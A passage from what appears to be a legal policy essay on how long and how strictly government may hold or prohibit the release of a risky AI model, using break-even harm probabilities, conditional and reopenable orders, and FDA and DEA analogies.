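The break-even rule supports requiring a greater chance of harm for a longer order, but it does not directly support a higher standard of proof. If officials think a model's chance of causing a disaster is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 9 per cent, the expected loss is the same as if they were certain the chance was 5 per cent. A cautious agency may dislike the uncertainty, but the rule gives the same result in both cases.

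The argument for stronger proof depends on doubts about the officials who estimate the danger. They may exaggerate it to avoid blame or because they dislike the developer. An exaggerated estimate does limited damage in a 30-day order but could cost billions of dollars in a year-long one, so it is worth spending several weeks and a few million dollars on a hearing and an outside review of the evidence before issuing the longer order. The risk of exaggeration is also a good reason to require more procedure for a prohibition even if Congress leaves the standard of proof unchanged.

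Before officials prohibit a release, they should also have to explain in a finding why more time would not help and why no narrower restriction would contain the danger. An extension doesn't need that finding, because officials extend a hold on the grounds that further testing might settle the matter. If the agency can't name anything it expects to learn during another 30 days, it is in effect asking for a prohibition and should have to meet the requirements for one.

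### Conditional and reopenable prohibitions

A conditional order costs less than a total ban, so weaker evidence can justify it. Suppose the government lets vetted customers use a model on the developer's servers for a year but bars a general release, and that this preserves 70 per cent of the model's value and averts 90 per cent of the harm. For a $1 billion harm, the break-even chance of harm falls from 78 per cent under a total ban to 55 per cent under the conditional order. For a $100 billion disaster, it falls from 3.5 to 1.2 per cent.

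Once such an order is available, the government needs much stronger evidence to justify going further. A total ban would sacrifice the remaining 70 per cent of the model's value to prevent only the last tenth of the harm. On the same figures, a ban is worthwhile only if the chance of harm exceeds 96 per cent for the $1 billion harm, or 20 per cent for the $100 billion disaster. A statute that lets officials choose only between release and a total ban therefore makes them compare the wrong options for most models.

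For Model M, the cheapest restriction might be an order that bars only the publication of its weights. If that costs $1 million a day, a 30-day order is worthwhile at the 1 in 420 chance if publication could lead to a disaster costing at least about $12.6 billion, or slightly fewer than 1,000 deaths. This assumes that attackers couldn't do the same harm through the developer's servers, which would still require the developer to repair the safeguards.

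A right to reopen a prohibition also lowers the standard for imposing one, if the right works. If the developer of a harmless model can get it cleared after 90 days, a year-long order costs $900 million, and the 90-day row of the table applies. The second review in S.5616 could have worked this way. But Vanda could ask the FDA to reconsider its hold at any time, and was still fighting it more than seven years after the first order. A right to reopen is worth little unless the agency must answer by a deadline and the developer knows what evidence would be enough.

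Someone also has to be able to gather that evidence. People may lawfully make or possess a Schedule I drug only for federally approved research, so a ban can prevent the studies that would show it was a mistake. The 2025 fentanyl law partly addressed this by simplifying the process for some researchers, who can begin work within 30 days of notifying the DEA if they already have a suitable registration. An order against an AI model should likewise let the developer and independent testers keep working with it in secure conditions. Otherwise, the developer will have no new evidence to submit when it asks officials to reconsider.
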